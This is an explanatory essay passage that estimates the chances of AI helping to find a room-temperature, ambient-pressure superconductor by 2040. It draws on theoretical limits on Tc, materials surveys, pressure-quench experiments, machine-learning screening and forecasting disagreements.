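No known law rules out the target. In a conventional superconductor, the kind physicists understand best, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs that move without resistance. Faster vibrations can keep the pairs together at higher temperatures. Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2024), in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature*, estimated the fastest possible vibration from

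*ħω* = *E*√(*m*e/*m*p),

where *E* is 13.6 electronvolts, the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, and *m*e/*m*p is the mass of an electron divided by that of a proton, or 1/1,836. Expressed as a temperature, the result is 3,680 kelvin. They expect superconductivity to survive up to a tenth or a fifth of that, which is 370 to 740 kelvin, and they argue that a similar bound applies to other ways of pairing electrons. This is only a rough estimate, but room temperature is below it.

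A lower ceiling probably applies to conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure. Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, analysed calculations for more than 20,000 metals. A standard formula gives the temperature below which a metal superconducts:

*T*c = (*ω*/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + *λ*)/(*λ* − *μ*(1 + 0.62*λ*))].

Here *ω* is the average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, *λ* measures how strongly the vibrations act on the electrons, and *μ* measures how strongly the electrons repel one another. The average frequency rarely exceeded 1,800 kelvin. Combining that value with a *λ* of 2 and a *μ* of 0.1 gives a transition temperature of 260 kelvin. But no metal in the data came close to having both that frequency and that *λ*, because *λ* tends to be larger when frequencies are low.

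The best compromises were two lithium hydrides, one containing silver and the other gold, predicted to superconduct at 83 to 116 kelvin depending on the method of calculation. Both are unstable, and compounds with higher predicted temperatures tended to be even less stable. Gao and colleagues conclude that physical law does not strictly limit superconductors to low temperatures, but that a conventional superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure is "extremely unlikely".

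This is strong evidence but not proof, because the survey does not cover every possible metal and the formula is reliable only up to a *λ* of about 1.5. *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (Sadovskii, 2025) argues that the coupling could become very strong before a metal becomes unstable.

An older limit, on superconductors, shows how much such limits depend on their assumptions. In the 1960s and 1970s, physicists expected that conventional superconductors would not work above 30 to 40 kelvin. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) explains that typical atomic vibrations correspond to about 400 kelvin, and superconductivity survives to about a tenth of that. The limit has held at ordinary pressure, where the conventional record is 39 kelvin. Researchers exceeded it with hydrogen-rich compounds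 under pressure and with copper oxides, whose electrons pair in a way that physicists still don't fully understand. Reaching still higher temperatures would require a more energetic "glue" between electrons, but it is harder to keep such a glue acting strongly on them.

The best existence proof is lanthanum hydride, which superconducts at the temperature of a home freezer, but only at a pressure comparable to that in the Earth's outer core. It shows that electrons can stay paired in fairly warm matter, but not that they can do so without the pressure, which is the point in dispute.

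The 2026 record offers some hope of keeping the benefit of pressure after removing it. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, used the copper oxide that had held the record since 1993. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, explains that they squeezed it to as much as 30 gigapascals, almost 300,000 times normal air pressure, and then quickly released the pressure. The quick release left small defects that seem to preserve part of the high-pressure state, much as diamond formed deep in the Earth survives at the surface. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had called this approach highly speculative for the compounds they studied. It now looks more credible, but it raised the record by 18 kelvin, and the target is another 142 kelvin away.

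Most of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments. No accepted theory reliably predicts the critical temperature of an unconventional superconductor, so researchers have to make and measure each candidate. 张 (2026) reports in *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径* that scientists have found more than 7,000 superconductors, nearly all by accident and only 20 through theoretical prediction.

Testing combinations of elements blindly would take too long. The record copper oxide contains five elements, and there are about 24 million ways to choose five elements from 80, not counting different proportions or arrangements. A thousand laboratories each testing one combination a day would need 66 years to try every combination once.

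AI can narrow this search. A team led by Aalto University in Finland used machine learning to pick promising combinations and quantum calculations to examine the best ones. The team predicted two new superconductors, and a group at Rice University made both and confirmed the predictions. 张 suggests that the method could eventually screen billions of materials. An editorial note with the article warns that gaps in the training data could make the software miss truly new structures, which may be the ones that matter most here.

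Steps that must be done one after another slow the search for superconductors less than they slow medicine. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature. Within about a month, other laboratories had made samples and found strong evidence that it did not. A single laboratory that completed one round of making and testing a week could complete about 500 in a decade, and robots might complete more. Turning a material into a cable takes longer. Copper oxides that superconduct in liquid nitrogen appeared in 1987, but utilities did not connect the first cables made from them to public grids until the early 2000s.

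Finding the material would take few resources compared with the other cases, but producing it might take many more if it had to go through extreme pressure. The diamond presses that reach such pressures typically hold a sample a tenth of a millimetre across, which weighs a few millionths of a gram, so a tonne would take more than a hundred billion samples. Factories do make synthetic diamond in bulk, but at only about 5 or 6 gigapascals.

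These answers support a rough estimate of perhaps 50 per cent for the chance that a suitable material exists and that somebody could make it. Nearly all of that chance comes from unconventional superconductors and materials that keep a high-pressure state.

| By | Chance of success if such a material exists | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 20% | 10% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% |
| 2100 | 80% | 40% |

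All these figures are judgements, and they already include the assumption that AI greatly speeds up the search. If the material exists, the most likely dates run from about 2040 to 2100. Because 2040 is at the early end of that range, it is reasonable to hope that AI will deliver the material by then, but the claim that it will is a poor prediction.

### Where careful forecasters can still disagree

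Two forecasters could accept every measurement above and still give very different chances of finding the material by 2040. A hopeful one might put the chance that it exists at 70 per cent and the chance of finding it by 2040, if it exists, at 45 per cent, which makes about 32 per cent overall. A doubtful one might choose 20 and 10 per cent, which makes 2 per cent.

The forecasters disagree partly because they read the history differently. Between 1993 and 2026 the record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure rose by about half a kelvin a year, and at that rate reaching room temperature would take about 260 more years. Between 1986 and 1993, after the discovery of the copper oxides, the record rose by about 16 kelvin a year, and at that rate the remaining rise would take nine years. The doubtful forecaster expects the slow rate to continue, while the hopeful one expects another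 discovery like the copper oxides and thinks AI makes it likelier. Such a jump has happened only once, so neither has a large sample to draw on.

They may also disagree about what AI can do without a good theory. Software trained on known superconductors should help a great deal if the next class resembles them. Otherwise, the search may depend on luck or on a new theory. An AI might produce that theory, as it has produced new mathematics, but a theory of superconductors has to match experiments as well as be internally consistent.

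Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found a similar division in the wider debate about AI. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about technical facts than about how technology changes in the long run. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. The trend was real, but Adams had no good reason to think it would continue for so long.

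Their argument fits claims about the whole future of technology better than claims about a single material. Forecasters who disagree about superconductors can name results that would change their minds. Doubters should become more hopeful if a material superconducts at 200 kelvin after being squeezed and released, and optimists should lower their expectations if ten years of AI-led searching produces no new record.
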